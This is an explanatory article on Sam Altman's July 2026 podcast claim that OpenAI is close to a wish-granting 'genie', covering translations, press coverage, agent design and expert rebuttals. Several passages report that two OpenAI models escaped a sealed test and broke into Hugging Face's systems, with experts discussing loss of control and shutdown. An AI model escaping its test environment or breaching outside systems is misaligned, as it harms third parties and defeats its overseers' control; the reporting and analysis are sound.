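# Sam Altman's July 2026 claim that OpenAI is close to a "genie" that can grant any wish

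## The interview and what Altman said

Sam Altman is the co-founder and chief executive of OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence (AI) company that makes ChatGPT. In an interview on the podcast Relentless, released on 25 July 2026, he said that "we" were close to creating a genie that could grant any wish. The genie was his metaphor for an AI system that does whatever a person asks. He added that the first wishes should benefit a great many people, and that getting what you ask for feels strange.

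Altman came to AI from startup investing. He was president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches very young companies, from 2014 to 2019, and he helped found OpenAI in 2015. The company's stated mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. When Altman spoke at a Stanford seminar, the host introduced OpenAI as the research and deployment company behind ChatGPT, DALL-E and Sora, in a transcript from STVP (2024), the university's engineering entrepreneurship centre. ChatGPT is a chatbot, DALL-E generates images, and Sora generated video until OpenAI closed it. Altman explained on Relentless that OpenAI had wanted to concentrate on AI that writes software, according to 茄子 (2026), in *奥尔特曼最新访谈：别指望AI开启每周4小时工作制*, an edited Chinese transcript from the technology outlet Zhidx. (The title means, roughly, "Altman's latest interview: don't expect AI to bring in the four-hour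 week".)

Ti Morse hosts Relentless under the tagline "Interviewing the greats", and his guests are mostly company founders. In the months before Altman's episode, he interviewed people who make drones, rockets and nuclear reactors, as well as the US energy secretary. The episode's title, "How to Start a Startup", echoes a talk on that subject that Altman gave at Stanford about ten years earlier. The episode runs for 69 minutes and 38 seconds. Morse dates it to 25 July in *Sam Altman* (2026), while Zhidx gave 26 July. Time zones probably explain the difference, since anything released after nine in the morning in San Francisco comes out the following day in Beijing.

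Much of the conversation was about building companies. Altman talked about keeping calm when a startup looks likely to die, praised the joint-stock company as a great invention, and admitted he had once opened TikTok to study it for Sora and scrolled for three hours. He was not launching a product when he mentioned the genie, and none of the accounts reports that he gave a specification for it.

*Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) recounts that the interview came out days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In the same conversation Altman said "We are now, like, in the singularity", and that line took most of the headlines. Of the 25 articles that the news tracker PULSE lists in *Sam Altman says we are in the singularity*,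 17 have "singularity" in the headline and two have "genie". This is partly why his English wording of the genie remark is hard to find, unlike that of the singularity remark.

### Agents, AGI, the singularity and alignment

An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to carry out a task with many steps. Altman divided AI products into three stages on the podcast. Chatbots came first, then coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex. Next he expects persistent agents, which keep working for days or longer without a prompt at each step and could act as AI employees or colleagues. A genie is easiest to picture as a later stage in this progression.

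Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no single definition. OpenAI's charter defines it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Fortune (2025) defined it as an AI that can understand, learn and perform any intellectual task a human can. A machine that granted any wish would have to exceed both definitions, because people wish for many things no human can currently deliver. It would be less ambitious than the charter's AGI in one respect, since a genie acts only when asked and the charter stresses autonomy.

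The singularity usually means the point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and speeds up its own improvement. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, adds that AI would by then have moved beyond human control and comprehension, and notes that nobody has agreed on a measurable threshold. Altman uses the word more loosely, and not for an event with a date. On Relentless in July, he described a steep exponential curve with no single moment of ignition, and then, as The VC Corner's *Sam Altman Says We're Already Living Inside the Singularity* quotes him, said "This is the moment." In December 2026, on a podcast from the investment firm a16z, he placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity", although in July he had spoken as if we were already inside it.

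Alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as its developers and users intend. Traditional stories about wishes often feature a misaligned genie, which grants the literal request instead of what the asker meant. In accounts of the interview, Altman's genie does not have this problem. The difficulties he raised were which wishes should come first and what it is like to have them granted.

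### The passage, sentence by sentence

The fullest written account is *Un genio que concede cualquier deseo* (2026), from RT en Español, the Spanish-language service of a Russian state broadcaster. The article links to the YouTube recording at 43 minutes and 23 seconds. The show notes of another podcast, This Week in Startups, list the same video as the Relentless interview. Altman spoke in English and RT printed his words in Spanish, so every RT quotation below is an English retranslation, which is decent evidence of what he meant but weak evidence of his exact wording.

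RT begins with the claim: "We are close to creating a genie capable of granting any wish." A Chinese story on the gaming site 3DM, *奥特曼惊人预言：AI将像“神灯精灵”一样实现人类愿望* (2026), which draws on the outlet Tech4Gamers, has almost the same sentence, with "genie of the lamp" instead of "genie". The two versions went through different languages and newsrooms but agree on "close", "creating" and "any wish", so it is fairly safe to attribute those words to Altman.

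It is harder to tell whom Altman meant by "we", and news outlets interpreted it differently. The Indian news app Inshorts took it to mean OpenAI, judging by the headline in PULSE's list. In Turkey, Kaya (2026) took it to mean humanity in *ChatGPT'nin patronu 'en büyük korkularımdan biri' diyerek açıkladı*. In Mexico, Michell (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman asegura que la IA está cerca de cumplir cualquier deseo* that AI itself is close to fulfilling any wish. Haberler's *OpenAI CEO'su* (2026), also Turkish, kept "we" in the headline but referred to AI in the summary.

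The rest of the interview does not make clear whether "we" means OpenAI or everybody. Altman uses it for OpenAI when he describes the company's mission, and for everybody when he says that we are in the singularity. OpenAI is the more natural reading here, because the sentence is about creating something and he heads a company that creates it, but this is still an interpretation. The difference matters because a claim about OpenAI's own unreleased work would draw on inside knowledge, while a remark about where the world is heading would not.

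RT paraphrased Altman as then saying that an advance like this demands a great deal of responsibility, and that his priority is for the first wishes to benefit society broadly. They should bring the world to a point where, in his quoted words, "many more people can have many more wishes".

Altman proposed giving other people more wishes, though genies in fairy tales forbid wishing for more. The idea resembles what he said about OpenAI's business earlier in the hour, when he told Morse that the company had to work out how to make AI extremely abundant, cheap and powerful and put it in everyone's hands. If a wish is a request to a computer, giving more people more wishes requires more chips, more electricity and lower prices. Altman presents this wider access to AI as a public good, and OpenAI sells that access.

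Reporters disagreed about whose wish would come first. Inshorts promised to reveal what Altman's own first wish would be. 3DM reported that humanity's first wish should be something good for all of humanity. RT referred to "first wishes" without saying whose they were. It is unclear from these accounts whether Altman meant making the first wish on everyone's behalf or advising the public on how to use theirs, which are very different roles for a chief executive.

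He then said that the range of what people could ask for is "incredibly broad and creative", according to RT. None of the July accounts gives an example. He gave some on the a16z podcast in December, when, according to Sanders, his predictions included nanobots, a space elevator and a cure for the common cold. These suggest that he meant "any wish" to include feats of engineering and medicine, well beyond the documents and software that people request from AI systems today, although he made the predictions more than four months later and on another programme.

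RT then reports, without quotation marks, that it will be exciting to discover what the technology can do, with human preferences and values always guiding it. This may closely paraphrase one sentence of Altman's or summarize several. In particular, "always" may be the RT writer's word. It turns a hope about how people will use the system into a promise about how the system will behave.

In the last part, as RT quotes it, you start making wishes, the computer grants them, and you think, "I didn't think it was going to work... Now what?" Altman called it a strange feeling. RT introduced this as a striking warning about the psychological impact that such "absolute power" will have on the human species, but the quoted words are much milder. They are also in the present tense, as if he were describing something that people who work with these systems have already begun to notice.

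In 3DM's version, the sentence about the computer granting wishes comes directly after the claim to be close, inside a single pair of quotation marks. RT puts the remarks about responsibility, breadth and human values between them. Either RT moved the wishes sentence to the end, where it makes a better finish, or somebody between the recording and 3DM joined two sentences that Altman spoke some way apart. The sentence reads as an explanation of what he means by a genie in 3DM's order, but as an afterthought about living with one in RT's.

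### Goal or forecast

As worded, the claim is a forecast, because "We are close to creating" is a judgement about how near the genie is. Both renderings include that judgement, and Altman doesn't call the genie a goal in either.

The word "goal" comes from 华尔街见闻's *AI将变成阿拉丁神灯，但别让少数人替你许愿*, a short item on a Chinese financial news site whose title warns against letting a few people make your wishes for you. It describes turning AI into a genie that can fulfil any human wish as OpenAI's "ultimate goal". The item paraphrases Altman without naming the interview, so it may blend things he said on several occasions. 3DM, in its own words, called the genie something like an ultimate vision that the AI industry is striving for. Altman himself made a forecast, but it is fair to infer a goal from it. He runs a company that builds such systems, says they are close and talks about his priority for their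 first use, so he is presumably trying to build them.

Altman's forecast has no date or test, and "close" could mean months or a decade. He has been more exact before. In January 2025, after rumours spread online that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI, he posted that the company had not built it and would not deploy it the next month, Fortune reported. Anyone could check the deployment claim by the end of February.

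"Any wish" has a similar problem. Taken literally, it includes wishes that contradict each other, such as those of two candidates who both want to win the same election, and no machine can grant both. The phrase therefore has to be read less literally. 3DM told its readers that the genie was only a metaphor for highly intelligent AI and did not mean that AI could really fulfil every wish. That is sensible, but it is 3DM's interpretation. Altman's reported words contain no such limit and don't indicate how much narrower a reading he would accept.

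Some accounts of the remark add that people would still choose what to ask for, but neither RT nor 3DM directly quotes Altman saying so. The addition seems to come from two paraphrases. One is RT's line about human preferences and values, which concerns what steers the system. In the other, from 华尔街见闻, Altman wants all of humanity to decide together which way the wishing goes, so that a few people cannot use safety as a pretext to monopolise control over the future. That is about collective power, and he did argue at length against such a concentration of control on Relentless. Neither paraphrase quite amounts to the claim that each user picks the problems and the machine solves them. The genie image may also have contributed to the idea, because a genie acts on somebody's request.

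The translations have probably also lost some filler words or hedges. Translators usually drop words like the "like" in "We are now, like, in the singularity", a line that survives in English. If Altman said that we were "kind of" close to a genie, or that it was "almost like" creating one, the Spanish and Chinese sentences would probably read just as they do now. Only the recording at 43:23 can show whether he did.

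## Altman's case that such a system is near

Altman did not say when the genie would arrive, but he spent much of the same interview explaining why he expects AI systems to do far more within a few years. He added to the argument on other podcasts over the following months. It rests on where AI products have been heading, how fast their underlying models improve, and what it would take to make them cheap, more than on any single breakthrough.

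### Three waves and an exponential

Altman's three waves, from chatbots through coding agents to persistent agents, differ in how much work they leave to the user. A chatbot gives an answer, which the user must then act on. A coding agent writes a program, runs it, and uses the error messages to fix it until it works. A company could give a persistent agent an ongoing job, such as keeping the accounts in order, and hear from it only when a decision was needed.

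Altman had described much the same progression in a 2025 talk to the venture capital firm Sequoia. He predicted that 2025 would be a year of agents doing work, "coding in particular", according to Inference by Sequoia's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’ for Your Life*. He was right about coding, and OpenAI has since reorganised around it.

He told Morse that he had developed enormous trust in exponential growth, whether in people, companies or models. In 茄子's transcript, he adds that the market has still not adjusted to the idea that models will keep improving this way. He said founders who believe it should plan products that are impossible or too expensive today but will be feasible in two to four years. He bases this expectation on the scaling laws, the regular relationship researchers have found between a model's performance and the computing power and data that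 go into it.

Altman's example was a startup about two weeks old, whose name he didn't know, that had rebuilt a suite of office software for a world in which AI systems handle the documents and spreadsheets. He felt that not long ago this would have taken a year, which implies a speed-up of about 26 times. At Startup School, an event for founders, he said that three months of work on his own first startup now takes seven minutes, as The AI Corner's *3 months of work now takes 7 minutes* (2026) reports. That is a speed-up of about 4,000 times, assuming 60 working days of eight hours. Both comparisons are Altman's own impressions and are about writing software.

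Altman blames inertia for the fact that most people's work has changed less than such fast progress would suggest. On David Senra's podcast in late August, he said he had expected GPT-4 to upend the software business when it appeared in 2023. It didn't, because customers kept buying the same tools from the same companies, according to 字母榜's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026). Altman himself has Codex but still copies and pastes his way through his email, as he has for twenty years. He thinks all the technical parts already exist, but that someone still has to make a product that changes how people use computers, as the iPhone did with phones. On this account, the genie could be technically close even though daily life has barely changed.

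### How an agent carries out a request

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers get it to run errands by wrapping it in ordinary software that stores a goal, connects the model to tools and runs it repeatedly. *Meet the OpenAI Engineer Leading ChatGPT's Biggest Transformation Yet* describes the engineer Thibault Sottiaux and the plan to merge Codex into a ChatGPT "super app". It predicts that the app will make dinner reservations and remind users about allergens. A user might type, "Book dinner for six on Friday, somewhere my sister can eat."

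The software stores that sentence as the goal and passes it to the model, along with a description of each tool the model may use, such as a calendar, a web browser and a messaging account. The model then writes a plan for finding out what the sister can't eat, when everyone is free, which restaurants would suit them and whether any of those has a table.

The system needs memory to know what the sister can't eat. A typical model keeps nothing from a conversation from one run to the next. It works from its context, which is all the text it can read at once. The product therefore stores notes separately, searches them and copies the relevant ones into the context, such as a mention of a sesame allergy from a conversation in March. Altman considers context the main current limit. According to 冷眸 (2026), in *Sam Altman最新访谈*, he told Senra that AI systems have too little useful information about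 what they are working on, and that future agents should be able to understand tens of thousands of pages of it.

The model outputs a command in a fixed format, such as a search for a table for six at half past seven, because it can't open a web page itself. An ordinary program reads the command, runs the search and adds the results to the model's context. The model then uses the results to output its next command. If the first restaurant is full, the model revises the plan and tries another. Sottiaux says an agent may write code, send a request directly to another company's software or browse the web, and the user won't see any of it.

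If every suitable restaurant is full, a chatbot would report that and stop, while a persistent agent can save its progress, set a timer, check for cancellations every hour and book a table when one becomes free, without anyone prompting it again.

Finally, the agent opens the confirmation page and checks the date, the number of guests and the menu against the goal. If the booking is for five people by mistake, the agent changes it. A booking is a verifiable task because the facts are on the page and easy to check. It is much harder to check whether the sister will enjoy the evening. Easy verification is probably one reason agents became good at software first, since a program either passes its tests or fails them.

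OpenAI showed something similar in a September video demonstration. Its new model GPT-6 Astra searched for food and booked a tennis court while also formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). These chores are modest, but they resemble wishes because the person says what they want and doesn't have to deal with the calendar, the browser or the failed attempts.

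Altman would also like an AI that, unlike a genie, acts before anyone asks it to. On the investing podcast Invest Like the Best in July, he described a personal AI that would listen to his meetings, read his files and watch his screen. *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* (龙, 2026) reports that it would keep "thinking" while he slept and present new ideas and tasks in the morning. He said he would pay a great deal for this. The user of such a system would spend more time approving tasks than requesting them. But Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that they do not want a future in which everything is automated entirely, TechRadar reported.

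### Abundant intelligence

An agent that works all night uses a lot of computing power, so Altman's case also depends on the price falling. He calls the aim "abundant intelligence", meaning AI that is good, plentiful and cheap enough to go into every product and service. OpenAI would sell it as a platform, much as a utility sells electricity, and let other companies build most of what people use. He wants everyone to have it partly because he fears what he calls AI authoritarianism, in which a few people or companies control the technology.

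Altman believes that demand for AI is practically unlimited once it is capable and cheap enough, and that modest margins on trillions of dollars of revenue would pay for training new models. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026), citing TIME magazine, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $40 billion in August, so reaching even $2 trillion would require about fifty times as much revenue.

When Morse asked about the biggest bottleneck, Altman named transistors first and then electricity. Each answer from a model takes an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips, so the supply of chips and of electricity to run them limits how many requests OpenAI can serve. Altman said that giving a supplier a delivery date for a chip or a turbine achieves little because the supplier has other priorities. OpenAI instead shows its core suppliers its upcoming models and what those models will make possible.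 He recalled on Invest Like the Best that nearly every cloud, chip and energy company he approached early on called the plan crazy, and that Microsoft was the first to say yes, though he now thinks OpenAI bet too little.

In a September 2025 blog post, *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman explained why a shortage of computing matters. He suggested that ten gigawatts of computing might be enough to find a cure for cancer or to give every student on earth a personal tutor, and that without more capacity someone would have to choose between them.

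Chips and electricity can help only with wishes that a computer can fulfil. Altman told Morse that even if ideas became plentiful, people would still want things to happen in the physical world. He finds it striking that OpenAI needs energy and robots to produce more intelligence, and that everyone will want those same things once intelligence is abundant. Robots could help build data centres, power plants and chip factories, which would make AI cheaper, and cheaper AI could help run more robots. He told Invest Like the Best that robotics would have its ChatGPT moment in two to three years, when ordinary people could type an instruction and watch a robot carry it out.

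Altman presents several of OpenAI's decisions as consequences of this plan. In early 2025, the company worried that it was buying more computing than customers would pay for, so it expanded into consumer apps and media to use the spare chips. Demand then grew much faster than expected, and he came to think the company was doing too many things. eWeek reported that OpenAI began winding down its Atlas browser, Sora and a partnership with Disney, and combined the Codex and ChatGPT teams. In Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, the interviewer told Brockman that, from the outside, OpenAI had seemed to be winning with consumers when it made the switch. Brockman talked of having "line of sight to much better models coming this year".

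Dropping Sora for coding agents had a precedent. Altman told Morse that OpenAI gave up a robotics project years earlier, as work on GPT-3 began. OpenAI now says it needs robotics again.

### Two essays from 2025

Altman had already made much of this argument in two essays on his blog in 2025. *Three Observations*, from February, covers the economics. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal step up in intelligence requires multiplying the resources by the same factor, such as ten. He also wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. (Moore's law, the trend in computer chips, was a doubling every 18 months.) He claimed that the value to society of steadily rising intelligence grows faster than exponentially.

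These claims help clarify what he means by exponential progress. If intelligence follows the logarithm of resources, then exponentially growing spending buys only steady gains in intelligence. The things that grow exponentially are the investment, the amount of AI a dollar buys and, in his view, the usefulness of the result. His argument also relies heavily on falling prices. If the next step up in intelligence costs ten times as much today and prices fall tenfold in a year, a buyer with a fixed budget can afford it a year from now.

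In the same essay, Altman predicted agents that would work like junior colleagues. A software agent would eventually do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company could do, on tasks lasting up to a couple of days. It would need a lot of supervision and be surprisingly bad at some things. He asked readers to imagine a million such agents in every field of knowledge work. His prediction for ten years out was not far from a genie: by 2035, anyone should be able to call on as much intellectual capacity as everyone in 2025 combined.

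*The Gentle Singularity*, from June 2025, gives nearer dates. Altman wrote that the takeoff had started and that agents that could do real cognitive work had arrived in 2025. He thought systems that could work out novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and robots that could do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027. He expected intelligence and energy to become wildly abundant in the 2030s, and the cost of intelligence to approach the cost of electricity as data centres came to build themselves. A genie would particularly suit the "idea guys" whom technical people in startups had long mocked for having ideas they couldn't build, and Altman thought they were about to have their day.

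His predicted date for robots has slipped a little since then, from 2027 to 2028 or 2029 (two to three years from July 2026). But a robot that ordinary people can instruct by typing is arguably more than he had promised before.

### The TIME interview and what followed

By the summer of 2026, Altman was describing AGI as very close. On Invest Like the Best in July, he said it had become hard to name things OpenAI's GPT-5.6 couldn't do, though he mentioned that it couldn't keep learning in real time or carry out complex physical tasks on its own. He also said people in 2019 would have called today's models AGI.

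A month later, Altman gave a date in interviews for *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), a TIME article about the company's plans. He expected OpenAI to have an internal system that it would call AGI by the end of 2026, eWeek reported. This is more specific than the genie remark but still hard for outsiders to check, because the system may not be public and OpenAI would decide whether it qualified. An earlier forecast is closer to what a genie would need. In September 2025, he told a German newspaper that he would be very surprised if there were no models by 2030 that could do things people cannot, Fortune reported.

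The TIME interviews also described Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, which was meant to work more like a persistent colleague than a chatbot. During a demonstration for customers, TIME watched 16 agents work together on a research-level mathematics problem. Altman said he expected Astra to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", which he had predicted for 2026 in *The Gentle Singularity*. OpenAI calls its larger ambition "personal AGI", which involves custom chips, consumer devices, humanoid robots and possibly brain-computer interfaces. Combined with the overnight assistant from July, the eventual product would take a goal, pick its own tools and sometimes act before anyone asked.

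When he made this forecast, OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning after its models broke into Hugging Face. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, left users to judge whether Astra met the definition, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." A few days earlier, Altman had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to AInauten's *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’ with Astra model release*. That fits oddly with his forecast, in the same few weeks, of AGI by the end of the year, but he may care more about what the systems can do than what people call them. Axios reported that Astra can lay out a circuit board and fill in a draft tax return from a wage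 statement, according to OpenAI, and that it helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. That improvement is an early example of the invention Altman had promised.

At OpenAI's developer conference on 29 September, Altman announced that the company had met its goal of having an AI research intern (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). This matters to his case because an AI that does AI research could speed up the other advances his case depends on.

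In October, Altman returned to the idea behind the genie without using the word. He told John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, that children of eight or ten now make complete video games from ideas no adult would have. He said they will never find this amazing because they expect it. If they think of something they want, he said, "The computer's supposed to make it" (Cheeky Pint, 2026, transcript of *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*).

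### What the case depends on

For Altman to be right that a genie is close, several things have to be true:

1. More computing power keeps producing better models at something like the past rate, and investors keep paying for it. eWeek cites reports that OpenAI plans to spend about $750 billion on computing through 2030.
2. Skill in software and mathematics carries over to work whose results are harder to check. Altman himself says that AI's abilities are extremely uneven.
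3. Agents stay reliable over long tasks. If each step has a 99% chance of success and any failure ruins the job, an agent will finish a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. It must therefore either make far fewer mistakes or catch and repair them.
4. Chips and electricity become plentiful enough for ordinary people to afford agents that run for days.
5. Robots improve soon after the models do. Otherwise, the genie can grant physical wishes only by getting people to do the work.
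6. The system does what the asker means, and it is safe enough for OpenAI to release. Altman said after the Hugging Face breach that AI development might have to slow down to give society time to adapt.
7. People change their habits and trust agents with their email, files and money. Altman has already found this slower than he expected, including in his own case.

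## How the press and outside experts read the remark

Most English-language headlines did not mention the genie. The two in PULSE's list that do are both from South Asia. Two others are about Altman's fear that a few companies will control AI, and two are about whether an AI could do his job. Headlines in Spanish, Turkish and Chinese mentioned the genie more often. One possible reason is that readers already know what a genie does, while "singularity" needs explaining.

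### The outlets that led with the genie

The Pakistani newspaper The News International published one of the first reports, *Are we closer to a real-life ‘genie’ that grants any wish* (2026), about twelve hours before RT en Español ran its story. The Bolivian site eju.tv then reprinted that RT en Español story under the same headline. RT also published a separate article on the singularity.

Much of the Turkish coverage came from a wire report by Demir (2026), *OpenAI CEO'su Altman, dünyada "yapay zeka otoriterliği" oluşmasından korktuğunu söyledi*, for the state-run Anadolu Agency. Its headline was about Altman's fear of AI authoritarianism, and its first sentence mentioned the genie. Haberler moved the genie to the headline, although the article's web address still contains the opening words of Anadolu's headline. Mynet's *ChatGPT'nin patronu açıkladı* (2026), which credits Anadolu, and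 Bozkurt's *Sam Altman'dan İddialı Yapay Zeka Çıkışı* (2026), on the popular site Onedio, also have genie headlines. Kaya's headline in the newspaper Dünya was about one of Altman's biggest fears, and the genie appeared only in the summary.

| Outlet and date | Headline, in English | Conditions reported with the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The News International, 26 July | Are we closer to a real-life "genie" that grants any wish | The wishes should benefit all of humanity |
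| RT en Español, 26 July | "A genie that grants any wish": Sam Altman's promise about the next generation of AI | The first wishes should benefit society; human preferences and values guide the system |
| Inshorts, in PULSE's list, 26 July | Altman claims OpenAI close to creating genie | A first wish, apparently Altman's own |
| Anadolu Agency (Demir), 27 July | OpenAI CEO Altman says he fears "AI authoritarianism" in the world | Benefit to humanity and wide access |
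| Haberler, 27 July | OpenAI CEO: We are close to a genie that will grant every wish | Wide and cheap access |
| Mynet, 27 July | ChatGPT's boss: "We are close to creating a genie that will grant every wish" | Benefit to humanity and wide access |
| Onedio (Bozkurt), 27 July | Bold AI statement from Sam Altman: "We are close to creating a genie that can grant every wish" | None in the summary |
| Dünya (Kaya), 27 July | ChatGPT's boss calls it "one of my biggest fears" | AI must not become an authoritarian power in a few hands |
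| La Verdad Noticias (Michell), 28 July | Sam Altman says AI is close to fulfilling any wish | None in the summary |
| 3DM, 28 July | Altman's astonishing prophecy: AI will grant human wishes like a "genie of the lamp" | The first wish should be good for all of humanity |
| 华尔街见闻, undated | AI will become Aladdin's lamp, but don't let a few people make your wishes for you | All of humanity decides which way the wishing goes |

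News outlets strengthened the claim in some ways and weakened it in others. RT's headline presented Altman's forecast as a promise, and 3DM's presented it as a prophecy. 华尔街见闻 called the genie OpenAI's ultimate goal, which doesn't imply that it is close, and added that this goal included material plenty and unlimited creativity for everyone.

The News International weakened the claim in its first sentence, which said humanity was in the "early stages" of developing a system that can do "virtually any task". A few paragraphs later, it restored "close" and "any wish". It also included an English version of the last part of the remark, in which "we" make wishes and didn't expect the computer to grant them, but left out Altman's "Now what?"

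Outlets differed more in how they reported Altman's conditions than in how they reported the claim itself. RT, 3DM and, loosely, The News International included his priority for the first wishes. Anadolu replaced it with a condition from elsewhere in the interview, that AI should be widely available and not create authoritarianism, so the Turkish outlets that followed Anadolu linked the genie to who would have access to it. Only RT and 华尔街见闻 included any of what Altman said about human choice.

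3DM was the most sceptical of the outlets that led with the genie. It said the remark sounded rather outlandish at first, even slightly dystopian, and that AI was still most valuable as an everyday assistant. It didn't explain what was dystopian about the remark, but two social media users quoted by The News International came closer to explaining it. One said the main lesson of the old stories about people who get what they wish for is to word the wish very carefully, and supposed that this was now called prompt engineering. The other asked how anyone would know that the system was fully aligned with us while it pursued the wish.

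### The outlets that led with the singularity

*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published by Fortune on 27 July, never mentions the genie. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO on AI surpassing human intelligence* (2026), a video of under two minutes from the same day, doesn't mention it in the headline or description. None of the four Business Insider headlines in PULSE's list, from 26 and 27 July, mentions it either. They cover the singularity claim, what "smart people" thought of it, Altman's fear of concentrated control, and whether people would want an AI as chief executive. On 28 July, the Chinese outlet Zhidx instead led with Altman's remark that AI won't bring in a four-hour working week.

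Reporters also changed the singularity remark. ABC News dropped the "like" from "We are now, like, in the singularity". The Jerusalem Post's *Has the AI Singularity Already Arrived?* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working with models at "the singularity point", where AI becomes better than humans at generating results. Altman had been talking about the present moment for everyone rather than the company's models.

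Reporters also knew whom to quote for and against the singularity because people were already arguing about it, whereas nobody had a known position on Altman's genie. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* recounts that Elon Musk had declared the singularity a few weeks before Altman did, and that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, had spoken in May of standing in its "foothills". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed the talk as speculative and "made up".

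### What the experts objected to

Most of the outside experts were therefore answering the singularity claim, not the genie claim. Either could be true without the other, since a system could carry out nearly every request without ever improving itself, or might improve itself and still be bad at doing what people ask. Altman also said that the singularity is here but that the genie is close, so a flaw in today's models is strong evidence against the first claim and weaker evidence against the second.

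Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, gave the broadest rebuttal in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He complains that the chief executives who use the word "singularity" have never defined it, and he finds that none of the several definitions he tries fits. If it means technology beyond human control, he says, it has not arrived, because people can still switch these systems off. In the Hugging Face breach, a human at OpenAI started the test, and Marcus argues that a physical firewall or ordinary safety filters would have prevented the breach. If the singularity means humans merging with machines, as the futurist Ray Kurzweil has proposed, Marcus says brain-computer interfaces are nowhere near good enough.

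Marcus also cites the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed anyone at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Of the definitions Marcus considers, this is the closest to a genie, because it combines superhuman ability with obedience.

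Marcus tests it with ten tasks from a bet he made 18 months earlier with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. An AI as good as the best humans should manage all ten, and by Marcus's count current systems could do at most two. This is also his best argument against the genie, because a system that fails at most of ten tasks is far from granting "any wish". But the count is from July, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and a single count can't show how quickly the score is rising.

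Marcus also draws evidence from the job market. He describes a "Klarna effect", named after the Swedish payments company, in which employers boast that AI has let them cut staff and then quietly rehire people. He cites a Wall Street Journal report that some executives now want more staff because of AI's costs and limitations. This suggests that in July companies couldn't get their work done just by asking AI to do it. But it is weak evidence of how close they were, since Altman himself blames slow habits as well as missing abilities for the modest change so far.

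Riemer and Peter, both academics at the University of Sydney, make a narrower and more technical case. They use mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge's 1993 definition of the singularity, in which machines improve themselves too fast for people to predict or control. The university republished their article on 31 July (University of Sydney, 2026).

Riemer and Peter first argue that training fixes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The model that broke into Hugging Face had the same weights afterwards, so it had learned nothing from the experience. To make it smarter, a company has to train it again, using new data that people have selected and tens of thousands of specialist chips. They concede that models now help to generate training data, tune prompts and write the software around themselves, but argue that humans start every one of these improvements.

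Second, they argue that a model has no goals of its own. An agent's goal is in the software around the model, and without that software the model does nothing. Human goals come from having a body that must eat and sleep. They also reject the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which machines are overtaking people, since AI drafts contracts better than nearly everyone but fails at things any child can do.

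The point about goals is a strong objection to the singularity but a very weak one to the genie, because a genie is supposed to have no wishes of its own. Altman described roughly that kind of system, one that does nothing until a person gives it a goal. The fixed weights are a bigger problem for his claim, as he conceded in his remark about real-time learning. The uneven abilities are the biggest problem, since "any wish" would include wishes for things the system can't do well.

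Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, told Fortune something similar. He said the singularity has two parts. In the first, an AI escapes its test environment and people lose control of it. In the second, an AI sets its own goals and sustains itself. He said the second "didn't happen at all", because the models were trying to finish a task humans had given them, though in a way the researchers hadn't foreseen, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson thought it mattered more whether AI systems stay aligned with what people intend. His description fits a genie that takes wishes too literally quite well, so his argument is less reassuring about an AI that grants wishes than it is about the singularity.

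Quiroz-Gutierrez himself argues that Altman's claim about the singularity is hard to refute. Kurzweil describes the singularity as an unmistakable break, but Altman describes it as beginning while life still seems normal and people remain in charge, so anyone can treat each new ability as another sign that it has arrived. The same criticism applies to Altman's claim about the genie, because he can always say it is "close".

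Yaniv Romano, an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science at the Technion in Israel, was the expert who thought Altman might be right. He told The Jerusalem Post that Altman uses "singularity" to mean that AI has become better than us at solving problems, and that there is good evidence current models can already do this. As an example, he cited a problem that ChatGPT solved and that nobody without extensive mathematical training could have. The newspaper went further in its summary, saying that models solve problems that "humans can't". Romano's agreement depends on a much weaker definition than Vinge's, one that doesn't include self-improvement. His version of the singularity is the closest of the experts' versions to the genie, because it is about getting answers to problems that people pose.

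Romano worried about checking those answers. He said that models can produce thousands of results that would take the best mathematicians years, and that verifying them takes even longer. Software that checks formal proofs line by line already reduces this work in parts of mathematics, but the answers to most wishes don't come with a proof. He also asked who would do the checking in ten or twenty years if today's students let AI think for them. Technion's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Solves Problems Humans Cannot?* (2026) summarized his concern as the question of who will verify the machine.

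### Self-improvement and Anthropic's 26%

A figure from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, soon cast some doubt on Riemer and Peter's claim that AI can't make itself smarter. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

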